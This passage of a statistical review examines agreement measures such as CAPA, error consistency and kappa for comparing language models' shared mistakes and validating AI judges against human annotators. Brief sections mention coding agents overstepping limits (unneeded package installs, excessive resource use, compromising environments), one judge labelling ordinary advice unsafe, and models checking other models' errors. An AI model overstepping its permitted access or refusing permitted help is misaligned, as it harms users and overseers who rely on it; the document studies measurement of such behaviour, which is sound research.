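CAPA combines these two terms in the same way as κ. The factor 1/(k − 1) assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Cohen's κ uses annotators' label frequencies, which would make no sense here because option A means something different in every question. For two models with p̄ = 0.5 on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/9, or 28%, compared with an expected overlap of 50% for error consistency.

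Two identical models that give the right option a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question have an observed agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their expected agreement is also 0.68, so CAPA is 0. With two options, CAPA's numerator is twice the covariance between the models' probabilities for the right option, and this covariance is 0 if either model's probability is the same on every question.

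A score of 0 makes sense if the models draw their answers at random, because each would be wrong on a random fifth of the questions, independently of the other. But if each model gives its most probable answer, as is usual in multiple-choice scoring, neither makes a mistake.

Identical models that do make mistakes are a harder case for CAPA. Suppose two such models choose the right option on 80% of two-option questions and the wrong one on the rest. Although they share every error, their CAPA is 0.26 if they always give their chosen option a probability of 0.8, 0.53 if they give it 0.9, and 0.94 if they give it 0.99. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CAPA is negative. Two raters both favor the correct option on all three questions, with a probability of 0.5 each time, but divide the remaining probability differently among the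 wrong options. Their CAPA is −0.128.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA so that two models that both give an option a probability of 0.999 show more agreement than two that both give it 0.8. In one of their examples, two models choose the same option on both questions. Goel and colleagues consider error consistency's score of 1 an overestimate and CAPA's 0.21 accurate. Counting confidence is reasonable for comparing probability distributions, but it makes CAPA hard to interpret as a measure of shared mistakes when some models are more confident than others. Goel and colleagues found that base models' probabilities roughly matched how often the models were right, while instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were overconfident. Two instruction-tuned models could therefore have a higher CAPA than two base models that chose exactly the same answers.

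The appendix describes a discrete version that removes the effect of confidence by giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Two identical models then score 1 if they make any mistakes, and their score is undefined if they make none. With two options, discrete CAPA is the same as error consistency.

The discrete version of CAPA can be well above zero for models that never share a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues give an example with six questions, where two raters are both right on five and choose different wrong answers on the sixth. Their score is 0.45 because they succeed on the same questions. This calculation uses a variant for free-text answers that sets the chance of matching wrong answers to zero. Goel and colleagues say that models "make more similar mistakes" as CAPA rises, which is true only if failing on the same question counts as a similar mistake.

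### What CAPA found

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study language models as judges. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and kept the 8,707 that made sense without their answer options. They computed CAPA from the multiple-choice answers of 39 models and nine judges. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key.

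Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between CAPA and the share of answers accepted. Accuracy could explain part of this, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to have a higher CAPA with a capable judge. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were significant for all nine judges. The raw correlation remained high with error consistency, which uses neither probabilities nor distinctions between wrong answers. An appendix gives averages of 0.90 for CAPA and 0.85 for error consistency.

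Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. The results could arise without such a preference. A judge grading without an answer key would give higher marks to models that share more of its mistakes, even if it couldn't tell which model wrote which answer.

The adjustment for accuracy is also imperfect, because the judges marked free-text answers while the accuracy figures came from multiple-choice questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which had a multiple-choice accuracy of 41%, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had 51%. But instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models did unusually well in free text, so Qwen2.5-7B's high acceptance rate may partly reflect correct answers.

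The second study concerned weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data used to train a larger one. Four weak supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples for three larger students. Across 15 tasks, this gave 180 training runs. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, ending above their supervisors' 79.2%.

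Student models gained more on tasks where they had a lower CAPA with their supervisor before training. The correlation was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. That gap may account for much of the raw correlation, because a student far behind its supervisor has more to learn and the gap also limits how much the two can agree.

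Results on individual test items are better evidence that students learn from a supervisor's strengths that differ from their own. The researchers also trained a version of each student on correct labels, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. When this version was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. When both were wrong, that student was right about 12% of the time, close to the rate at which answers flipped when the researchers just changed the training examples.

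For the third result, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

Shared difficulty alone could produce such a rise. Suppose weak models guess on every question of a ten-option test, while stronger models all know the easier half and guess on the rest. The weak models have a CAPA of 0. The stronger ones have an accuracy of 55% and a CAPA of 0.33, although their wrong answers are still guesses and match no more often than before. The 130 models included very small ones, such as the 160-million-parameter Pythia, so less guessing by stronger models probably explains at least part of the trend.

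Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty was a confounder by sorting the questions by how many models got them right. CAPA, averaged over all the accuracy groups, hardly varied with difficulty and was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that stronger models are still more alike than weaker ones when the questions are equally difficult. They showed only that average similarity is about the same on easy and hard questions.

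The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned them on similar data, but overconfidence would also raise the models' CAPA. Comparing the two slopes using discrete CAPA would help distinguish these explanations.

Mishra and colleagues gave eight models the same questions in 20 languages and used CAPA to compare each model's answers across languages. Larger and more accurate models were more consistent. Different models also agreed more with each other in languages with more Wikipedia articles (r = 0.92). Models presumably guess more, and less confidently, in languages they have seen less of, so this result has the same two weaknesses as the leaderboard trend. Mishra and colleagues report that their results also hold with Cohen's κ and Scott's π, but neither corrects for accuracy.

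### Agreement when both models are wrong

Restricting the comparison to questions that both models get wrong avoids the guessing problem. In the example above, wrong answers then match one time in nine for both the stronger and the weaker models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

The study covers 71 models on HELM and 349 on the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options. Two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on HuggingFace. Random choice would give 33% and 13%. The two leaderboards look much more alike after the usual correction for chance, with scores of 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for HuggingFace.

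Some pairs of models agree so closely that they seem likely to share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They then used regression to predict agreement from each model's accuracy, the product of the two accuracies, and whether the models had the same developer. For HuggingFace they added base architecture, size and a few other features. The next table gives the predicted agreement for models from different developers (and, on HuggingFace, with different architectures and otherwise average characteristics). "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average accuracy.

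| Leaderboard and questions counted | Both low | One low, one high | Both average | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, both wrong | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| HuggingFace, both wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| HELM, at least one wrong | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| HuggingFace, at least one wrong | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The effect of accuracy is large on HELM but small on HuggingFace. One reason may be that the HuggingFace models came from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so the sample included few weak models.

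The last row comes from an appendix that counts every question at least one model gets wrong. On this measure, two accurate models agree no more than two inaccurate ones, and agreement depends on whether the models have similar accuracies. These rates are not corrected for chance, so the result does not contradict the trend. If two models err independently and each is wrong half the time, both are wrong on a third of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If each is wrong a fifth of the time, that share is only a ninth. So if agreement stays level as accuracy rises, its excess over chance grows.

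When two models were both wrong, having the same developer raised their agreement by 0.07 on HuggingFace but only 0.02 on HELM. The HELM effect was less than half that of a one-standard-deviation difference in one model's accuracy. Sharing a base architecture added 0.08 on HuggingFace. Li and Hai estimated latent correlations among 28 models on yes-or-no tasks and, after adjusting for capability and task, could not distinguish the effect of sharing a model family from zero. Open-weight models from different families had latent correlations of about 0.6 on average on these tasks. Getting a second opinion from another company's model may therefore help less than one would hope.

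*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tests what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. A model used as a judge in this way overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A model's score rises whenever it and the judge give the same wrong answer, and falls whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate and a model is 60% accurate. If their errors were independent and each question had four options, they would give the same wrong answer on about 3% of questions, and the model would be right where the judge was wrong on 12%, so the model would lose about 9 points. The model can gain only if the judge's errors are mostly on questions the model also gets wrong, and their wrong answers often match. The overrating of weaker models is therefore good evidence of shared errors, and favoritism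 isn't needed to explain it.

The researchers acknowledge two limits of their measure. It treats all wrong answers as equal, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them. It also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions. Both limits matter for the trend with accuracy, because a strong model and a weak model fail on different questions.

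In a third dataset from the study, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' errors, defined as the model's rating minus a person's. Because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, any mistake in it affects both errors. If two models and the person all made independent mistakes of the same typical size, the models' errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. The baseline of 0.65 in the study's regression is therefore weaker evidence that models share errors than it appears.

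Forecasting has a similar difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But chance in the outcomes makes forecasters' errors correlate, because they are all predicting the same events. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, forecasters who all gave the best possible probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people partly accounts for this, but only if the human figures came from equally unpredictable questions.

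### When at least one model errs

Tieman and Markou count every question that at least one model gets wrong, because they want to know whether a second model would expose the first one's errors. A question on which only one model fails is a success for that purpose. They tested 38 models, including some released in 2026, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers compared each of one model's five answers with each of the other's, which makes up to 25 pairings per question. Their observed rate is

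pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer.

If q₁ and q₂ are the models' error rates, the rate expected by chance is

q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂) × h.

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimate h for each question from the other 36 models and average over the questions that both models in the pair got wrong at least once. They then apply the usual correction to get a κ.

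This leave-pair-out baseline replaces CAPA's assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options. If 90% of all wrong answers to a ten-option question go to one option, two wrong answers will match at least 81% of the time, while CAPA's baseline would be 11%. Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread predicts. Under their baseline, two models don't score as more similar than expected just because they both chose a wrong answer that all models tend to choose.

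The cost, as with the adjustments for item difficulty, is that the baseline can hide errors that all 38 models have in common.

Only the choice among wrong answers has a baseline for each question. The probability that both models are wrong is still calculated from their overall error rates, so shared difficulty still affects the score, as Tieman and Markou acknowledge. On a two-option test, shared difficulty gives the two coin flippers from the discussion of item difficulty a κ of 0.22, because both are wrong on a third of the questions that at least one gets wrong, compared with the one seventh expected from their error rates.

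The observed rate splits exactly into two parts, which makes it possible to see where a result comes from:

same wrong answer, given at least one error = joint failure × error agreement.

Joint failure is how often two models are both wrong when at least one is, and it includes the effect of some questions being hard for both. Error agreement, the measure used for HELM and HuggingFace, is how often their answers match when both are wrong.

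Tieman and Markou used both parts to test a way of predicting shared errors without an answer key. They measured how much better two models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts compress together than apart, adjusting for length and the characters used. Models whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers. The average κ was 0.17 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar replies and 0.09 for the fifth with the least similar. After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest (−0.22) but negative on all ten benchmarks, and the association held for both joint failure and error agreement.

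Committees of five models chosen for dissimilar replies gave slightly fewer wrong answers under majority vote (11.4 per 100 questions) than randomly chosen committees of similar capability (12.7).

The leave-pair-out baseline hardly changes which pairs of models look most alike. On eight benchmarks with fixed options, Tieman and Markou computed CAPA from the same pairings of answers, and its ranking of the pairs had a correlation of 0.93 to 1.00 with theirs. When they reduced each model's five answers to its most common one, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.98. The values differed more than the rankings, with CAPA tending to be higher because it counts the appeal of tempting options as similarity. Either measure is adequate for choosing the least similar pair from a list. The leave-pair-out baseline is better for showing that a pair shares more errors than chance would produce, although it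 does not remove the effect of shared difficulty.

### What happens when errors become rare

All of these measures depend on errors, and more accurate models make fewer. Two models that are each 80% accurate and err independently would both be wrong on about 560 of the 14,042 HELM questions. At 95% accuracy they would both be wrong on only about 35, so an agreement rate based on those questions would be very imprecise.

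Tieman and Markou had this problem with current models. They required at least 30 usable questions per pair of models, and 141 of the 703 pairs had fewer on AIME, a mathematics competition with 90 questions in their set. They had to leave GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, out of their analysis of five-model committees because only 1,414 of about 500,000 possible committees had enough questions that all five models got wrong. They note that such saturation pulls their associations towards zero.

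The remaining errors are also of a different kind. Suppose 10% of the questions on a four-option test contain a trap that leads every model to the same wrong answer. Weak models know 40% of the answers and guess on the remaining 50%, while strong models know everything except the traps. When both models in a pair are wrong, two weak models agree 51% of the time and two strong models agree 100% of the time. Yet the strong models share wrong answers on only 10% of the test, compared with 19% for the weak models. Agreement rises because the strong models no longer make scattered guessing errors but still fall for the same traps.

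Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, and they are worse because the benchmark can record a shared error when both models are right. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors comes from questions with a wrong key. The next table assumes that the key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, and that two models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, so they share no real errors beyond chance.

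| True accuracy of both models | Agreement when both are marked wrong | Error consistency | Discrete CAPA | κ of Tieman and Markou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 46% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes that the other models behave in the same way, so the baseline for matching answers is exact. κ still rises, because both models are marked wrong on the same mislabelled questions. Whichever of these measures is used, the only remedy is to check the answer key. Checking just the questions on which strong models agree with each other but not with the key would catch most of the mislabelled questions that raise κ.

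### Whether better models err more alike

The claim that better models err more alike holds up under most of the measures, though not all of them test it equally well.

| Measure | Correction for chance | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Accuracy | Rises |
| CAPA with probabilities | Accuracy, even spread of wrong answers | Rises |
| Discrete CAPA | Accuracy, even spread of wrong answers | Rises |
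| Jensen–Shannon divergence between answer probabilities | None | No clear trend |
| Agreement when both are wrong | None, but random choice would give a known rate | Rises strongly on HELM, slightly on HuggingFace |
| Agreement when at least one is wrong | None | Rises on HELM, not on HuggingFace |

The first four results come from Goel and colleagues and the last two from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Because discrete CAPA and error consistency rise, confidence cannot be the whole explanation. The exception, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is weak evidence against the claim. It compares the two models' full probability distributions, so two weak models that spread their probabilities evenly look very similar even though their predictions are uninformative.

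These results are less independent than the number of rows suggests, because both studies used the same HuggingFace leaderboard. Both also predate the strongest current models. Tieman and Markou tested newer models, but they held capability fixed instead of studying it.

The questions are still the weakest part of the evidence. As models improve, they guess less, which raises CAPA and error consistency. Guessing less doesn't raise agreement when both models are wrong, but a growing share of the questions that measure counts have a tempting wrong answer or an incorrect key. The trend in each measure could therefore occur without models becoming more alike in how they think or what they have learned. A convincing test would compare pairs of strong models with pairs of weak ones on the same questions, using a checked answer key. It would also need a baseline for each question that covers both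 the chance of failing and the choice of wrong answer. The baseline would have to account for the models' ability, since a question that is hard for weak models may be easy for strong ones.

For someone who wants one model to check another, similarity is only part of the matter anyway. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models make the same mistake on a true-or-false claim as

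P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + φ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂),

where φ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, two models at 60% accuracy with unrelated errors are both wrong on 16% of claims. Two models at 90% with a φ of 0.5 are both wrong on 5.5%. The better pair errs far more alike and still lets fewer mistakes through.

Gorbett and colleagues tried to make errors less correlated by pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to determine whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing across families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so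 choosing a checker by its developer would be a poor substitute for measuring how often it misses the same errors as the model it checks.

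## Agreement between AI judges and human annotators

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, because having people read them all would be too slow and expensive. They usually justify this by reporting how often the judge gives the same verdict as a person. Here κ serves its original purpose of comparing two raters' labels, though raters who agree may both be wrong.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. Each item is a pair of answers. For the 2,391 pairs in MT-Bench, experts chose the better answer or called a tie. The labels mark the objectively correct answer in JudgeBench (350 pairs) and the preferred one in RewardBench (2,981 pairs). Raw agreement was higher than κ for every judge on every benchmark.

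| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Average disagreement | Average κ | Raw agreement minus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.44 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9% | 0.55 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8% | 0.81 | 10.2 points |

Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation". They conclude that raw agreement overstates how well a judge discriminates, by an amount that depends on the benchmark, not the judge.

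### Raw agreement minus κ

With Aₒ again for observed agreement and Aₑ for chance agreement, subtracting κ from Aₒ gives

Aₒ − κ = Aₑ(1 − Aₒ) / (1 − Aₑ) = Aₑ(1 − κ).

The gap is therefore positive whenever chance agreement is above zero and the judge disagrees with people at least once. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from Cohen's correction, so finding a positive gap in all 21 judges is not evidence about judges. But the size of the gap depends on the judge, because 1 − κ is smaller for a judge that agrees more with people. On JudgeBench, the gap ranges from 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B.

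If chance agreement is 50%, the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement equals the share of items on which the judge and people disagree. This is nearly true for JudgeBench and RewardBench. RewardBench has the smaller gap mainly because judges agree with its labels more often. On MT-Bench, however, the gap is more than twice the share of disagreements, which needs another explanation.

### Ties on MT-Bench

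Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ on MT-Bench, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9%. Solving the κ formula for chance agreement gives 1 − 0.151/0.489, or about 0.69.

The labels that Norman and colleagues describe cannot produce a chance agreement of 0.69. They say the MT-Bench labels are balanced between "first answer", "second answer" and "tie", and put chance agreement at about one third. If people use the three labels equally often, each of the judge's labels has a one in three chance of matching, so chance agreement is exactly one third however often the judge uses each label. A raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a κ of 0.77. Without ties, two balanced labels would give a κ of 0.70. For two labels to give a chance agreement of 0.69, both raters would have to favor the same position about 81% of the time, assuming they used the labels at the same rates.

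The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The raw figure excludes every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't specify whether κ also excludes ties, but a chance agreement of one third makes sense only if ties are included. If people called 15.5% of the pairs ties, the judge never did, and both split their other verdicts evenly, the judge could match people on 84.9% of the remaining pairs and have a κ of 0.51 over all pairs, which are Gemini's two numbers. These numbers would also fit if a third of the pairs were ties and the judge matched about a third of those.

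Krippendorff's α, which penalizes raters more than κ does for using the labels at different rates, supports the same conclusion. On MT-Bench, α is lower than κ for all 21 judges. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two are identical to three decimal places. This pattern would arise if judges called ties at a different rate from people. A preference for the first or second answer can't explain it, since Claude Opus 4.6 has almost none and its α is still 0.480, against a κ of 0.489.

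If so, much of the MT-Bench gap comes from comparing a score without ties to one with ties. Over the same items, Gemini's gap would be 21 points in the first scenario and 16 in the second, instead of 34. The individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, would settle the question.

They explain the large gap between raw agreement and kappa differently, writing that balanced labels raise chance agreement. But the formula for kappa implies that when two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are balanced. At a raw agreement of 85%, the gap is 7.5 points for three balanced labels, 15 for two balanced labels, and 68 for two labels with a 90/10 split. Other things being equal, a benchmark with three balanced labels should therefore have the smallest gap of the three.

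### The order of the answers

RewardBench shows how much κ can depend on an arbitrary choice. The standard way of loading it for judges that write out a verdict puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the human label is always "first". As when only one of two systems is perfect, κ is then automatically 0. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got a κ of 0.898. An even shuffle also fixes chance agreement at 50%, which makes κ equal to 2Aₒ − 1. It then ranks judges exactly as raw agreement does. (The published rankings differ slightly, perhaps because of how the study handled verdicts that named neither answer.)

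A judge can also be highly consistent across repeated runs yet agree poorly with people. Qwen 3 8B had an α of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge that the study reran. But on JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the two answers were swapped, and its κ with the labels was only 0.29. The study therefore recommends swapping the answers as well as rerunning the judge.

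The rankings deserve less weight. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which the study treats as a sign that a judge's quality doesn't transfer between benchmarks. But the 21 values of κ on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so adjacent judges in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average, while the 95% margin of error for a single judge is roughly ±0.03. The paper gives no confidence intervals, on the grounds that it used each benchmark in full. On JudgeBench the margin is wider, about ±0.08 for a κ of 0.6, but the judges are also much further apart (0.27 to 0.88).

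### Judges that look for rare violations

A κ near zero is sometimes an accurate sign that raters agree little beyond chance, even when raw agreement is high. Researchers usually attribute such values to the prevalence paradox and disregard them.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to look for misbehavior in the logs of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. To check the judge, three annotators labelled 200 runs, and their majority label was compared with the judge's. Gemini-3-Flash matched the majority on 92.5% of runs for environment violations, such as installing packages that the task didn't need, and on 93.5% for excessive use of resources, but κ was −0.01 and −0.02 respectively. Do and colleagues attribute the low κ to the rarity of violations, which they say "mechanically" deflates it, and they made Gemini-3-Flash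 their main judge.

If the published agreement and κ come from the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits all three tested judges. In those counts, people found one environment violation, which all three judges missed, and people confirmed none of the violations the judges reported. The table also includes a hypothetical judge that never reports a violation.

| Judge | Runs flagged | Flags people confirmed | Raw agreement | κ | PABAK | AC1 |
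|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14 | 0 | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 0 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Never flags anything | 0 | – | 99.5% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The useless judge scores best on every measure. PABAK and AC1, the usual substitutes for κ when labels are unbalanced, give a judge high scores for not flagging rare events. κ correctly shows that the judges' flags were no better than chance, but it is −0.01 both for a judge with three false alarms and for one with 51. Only the counts show both the chance-level flagging and the number of false alarms.

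For resource use, the same arithmetic gives three violations according to people and ten according to Gemini, with none in common.

The check included very few true violations, so it can't show how many the judge would miss in general. It is more informative about false alarms. People confirmed none of the 14 environment flags, so the share they would confirm in general is probably below about 23%. One of the benchmark's headline results, that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of system tasks, comes from Gemini's flags. The 200 runs mix several kinds of task, so the judge may do better on system tasks than it did overall, but this sample doesn't support the 53% figure.

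Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The annotators had to label ambiguous cases of resource use as "no violation", while the judge's prompt listed examples of excessive use and had no such rule. The annotators' guidelines were also much more detailed about what not to count as an environment violation. A judge with a looser definition will flag more runs even if it reads the logs correctly. Giving both sides the same instructions would have been an easy way to remove this difference.

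κ separated the judges better on a more common type of violation. On whether an agent had read the right files, Gemini matched people on 96.5% of runs, with a κ of 0.85. The other two judges each matched people on 85% of runs, but their κ values were 0.08 and −0.01. People seem to have flagged about 15% of these runs, so a judge that never flagged one would also have matched people on about 85%.

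### Judges compared with each other

Some studies have no human labels and check whether several AI judges agree with each other. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate the same answers on six criteria. One group of questions asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and another concerned violence and other overt harms.

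For the English answers to the first group, the judges agreed in 73.8% of comparisons on whether an answer was safe, with an α of −0.04. They agreed in 99.8% on whether the model had refused to answer, but α was only 0.40 because refusals were very rare. Refusals were common in the second group, where agreement on them was slightly lower, at 95.5%, but α was 0.90.

The α of −0.04 for safety has a different cause from the rare-label cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. If five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe, they agree in 67% of comparisons, but α is −0.20. Each judge in this example is consistent, but they apply different standards. A reader who blamed label imbalance for the low α would miss a real dispute about what "safe" means.

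Vishnubhotla and colleagues report raw agreement alongside α throughout and treat a judgment as reliable only if both are high. This is stricter than falling back on raw agreement, and it rules out some cases where high agreement is uninformative. For example, GPT-4o-mini, which had also written all the answers, gave identical safety verdicts on the advice in all six languages. Agreement was 100%, but α was undefined because the judge used only one label. However, requiring both measures to be high means that a judge can never pass if it correctly finds nothing wrong in a set with nothing wrong.

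In *ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026), three judges decided whether a weak model had failed on prompts that another model had made harder. Pairs of judges agreed 80–87% of the time, but κ was between −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal considers κ unreliable here because nearly every verdict was "fail", and reports disagreement by type of task instead. The judges never disagreed on reasoning tasks but did on a third of the instruction-following ones.

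This breakdown shows where the judges differ, which a single coefficient can't, but it doesn't show who is right. Three judges that always answered "fail" would never disagree either. The κ values are consistent with 30 prompts (the paper gives 45) on which the judges passed one, three and three responses, with no response passed by more than one judge. The pipeline kept attacking until it had confirmed a failure, so a response that all three judges passed would not have ended the search. Leaving out these joint passes pushes κ below zero however well the judges agree in general.

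### Choosing what to report

Researchers who replace κ with AC1 or PABAK can hide a distinction that their argument depends on. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied AI judges that prefer answers with citations. They wanted to know whether telling a judge to ignore citations also makes it overlook real differences in quality. Two annotators compared pairs of correct answers in which the answer without citations was either slightly more specific or had clearly more complete reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report PABAK and AC1 for agreement between the annotators because κ "is known to collapse" when one label dominates.

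| Difference in quality | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | κ | Both annotators prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 0.31 | 1 of 100 |
| Clear | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 91 of 100 |

The values in the κ column can be calculated from the published counts. By AC1, the annotators are almost equally reliable on both sets, but κ shows that they could reliably pick out the better answer only when the difference was clear. In the first set, at least one annotator preferred the better answer on five pairs, but both did on only one. Zhao and colleagues rightly conclude that the slight differences are near the limit of what people can see, but they base this on the last column, not on the coefficients.

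As with error consistency, publishing the counts for all four combinations of judge and human labels is best when a judge uses two labels. When violations are rare, the useful summaries are the share of the judge's flags that human annotators confirm and the share of violations identified by annotators that the judge also flags.

Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the second share because, at one violation in 200 runs, finding 50 violations would take about 10,000 labelled runs. Fewer labels are needed if people check the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their actual sizes. The sample of unflagged runs still has to be large. If people find no violations in 300 of them, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is twice the overall rate in this example. An unweighted κ from this combined sample isn't comparable with one from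 a random sample, because over-representing flagged runs changes how common each label is.

### Published values in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to judge clinical text and other medical material. Ten of the studies in the comparison reported κ between a judge and human experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. Thirteen reported raw agreement, from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%.

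The range of κ leaves out some bad results, so it looks more reassuring than it should. In one of the ten studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.78 on original medical concepts and 0.24 on ones the researchers had altered. The 0.24 seems at least as relevant as the 0.78, because altered concepts are the ones a judge needs to catch.

The size of the validation set also matters. With two balanced labels, a κ of 0.78 has a 95% margin of about ±0.12 on 100 items and ±0.05 on 500. The interval for 100 items would cover most of the range of published values. One study of raw agreement used 500 human-reviewed samples, and another used 13,290 statements from hospital records. Statements about the same patient are not independent, so the second set is less informative than 13,290 independent statements would be, and a bootstrap should resample patients rather than statements.

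The review uses one study to illustrate the gap between raw agreement and κ. The study's judge had a raw agreement of 80% but a κ of 0.59, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one rating being much more common than the others. These values correspond to a chance agreement of about 51%. With two labels, a nearly even split would produce that level of chance agreement, so the explanation would hold only if there were more categories.

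More troublingly, the agreement rate can depend on the choice of reference. One judge agreed with *at least one* expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard gets easier to meet with every expert added. If three experts and a judge all answered yes or no by coin toss, the judge would match at least one expert 87.5% of the time.

### When people disagree with each other

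Mistakes in human labels limit a judge's κ, just as people's random errors limit a vision model's. Suppose yes and no are equally common, each person is right 80% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Then κ between two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ is (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

| Compared with one person | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, 80% accurate | 68% | 0.36 |
| A judge, 95% accurate | 77% | 0.54 |
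| A perfect judge | 80% | 0.60 |

This judge is far more accurate than the people checking it, even though its κ of 0.54 with them looks mediocre. Even a perfect judge would reach only 0.60, the square root of the κ between two people. Dividing 0.54 by 0.60 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

Noisy labels could also explain why the judges' scores barely differ on MT-Bench. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on it, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness rather than preference. If two MT-Bench experts agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.3, even a perfect judge would score about 0.55 by the square-root rule. The human–human κ on the same pairs, with ties treated the same way, would show how much higher the judges could have scored.

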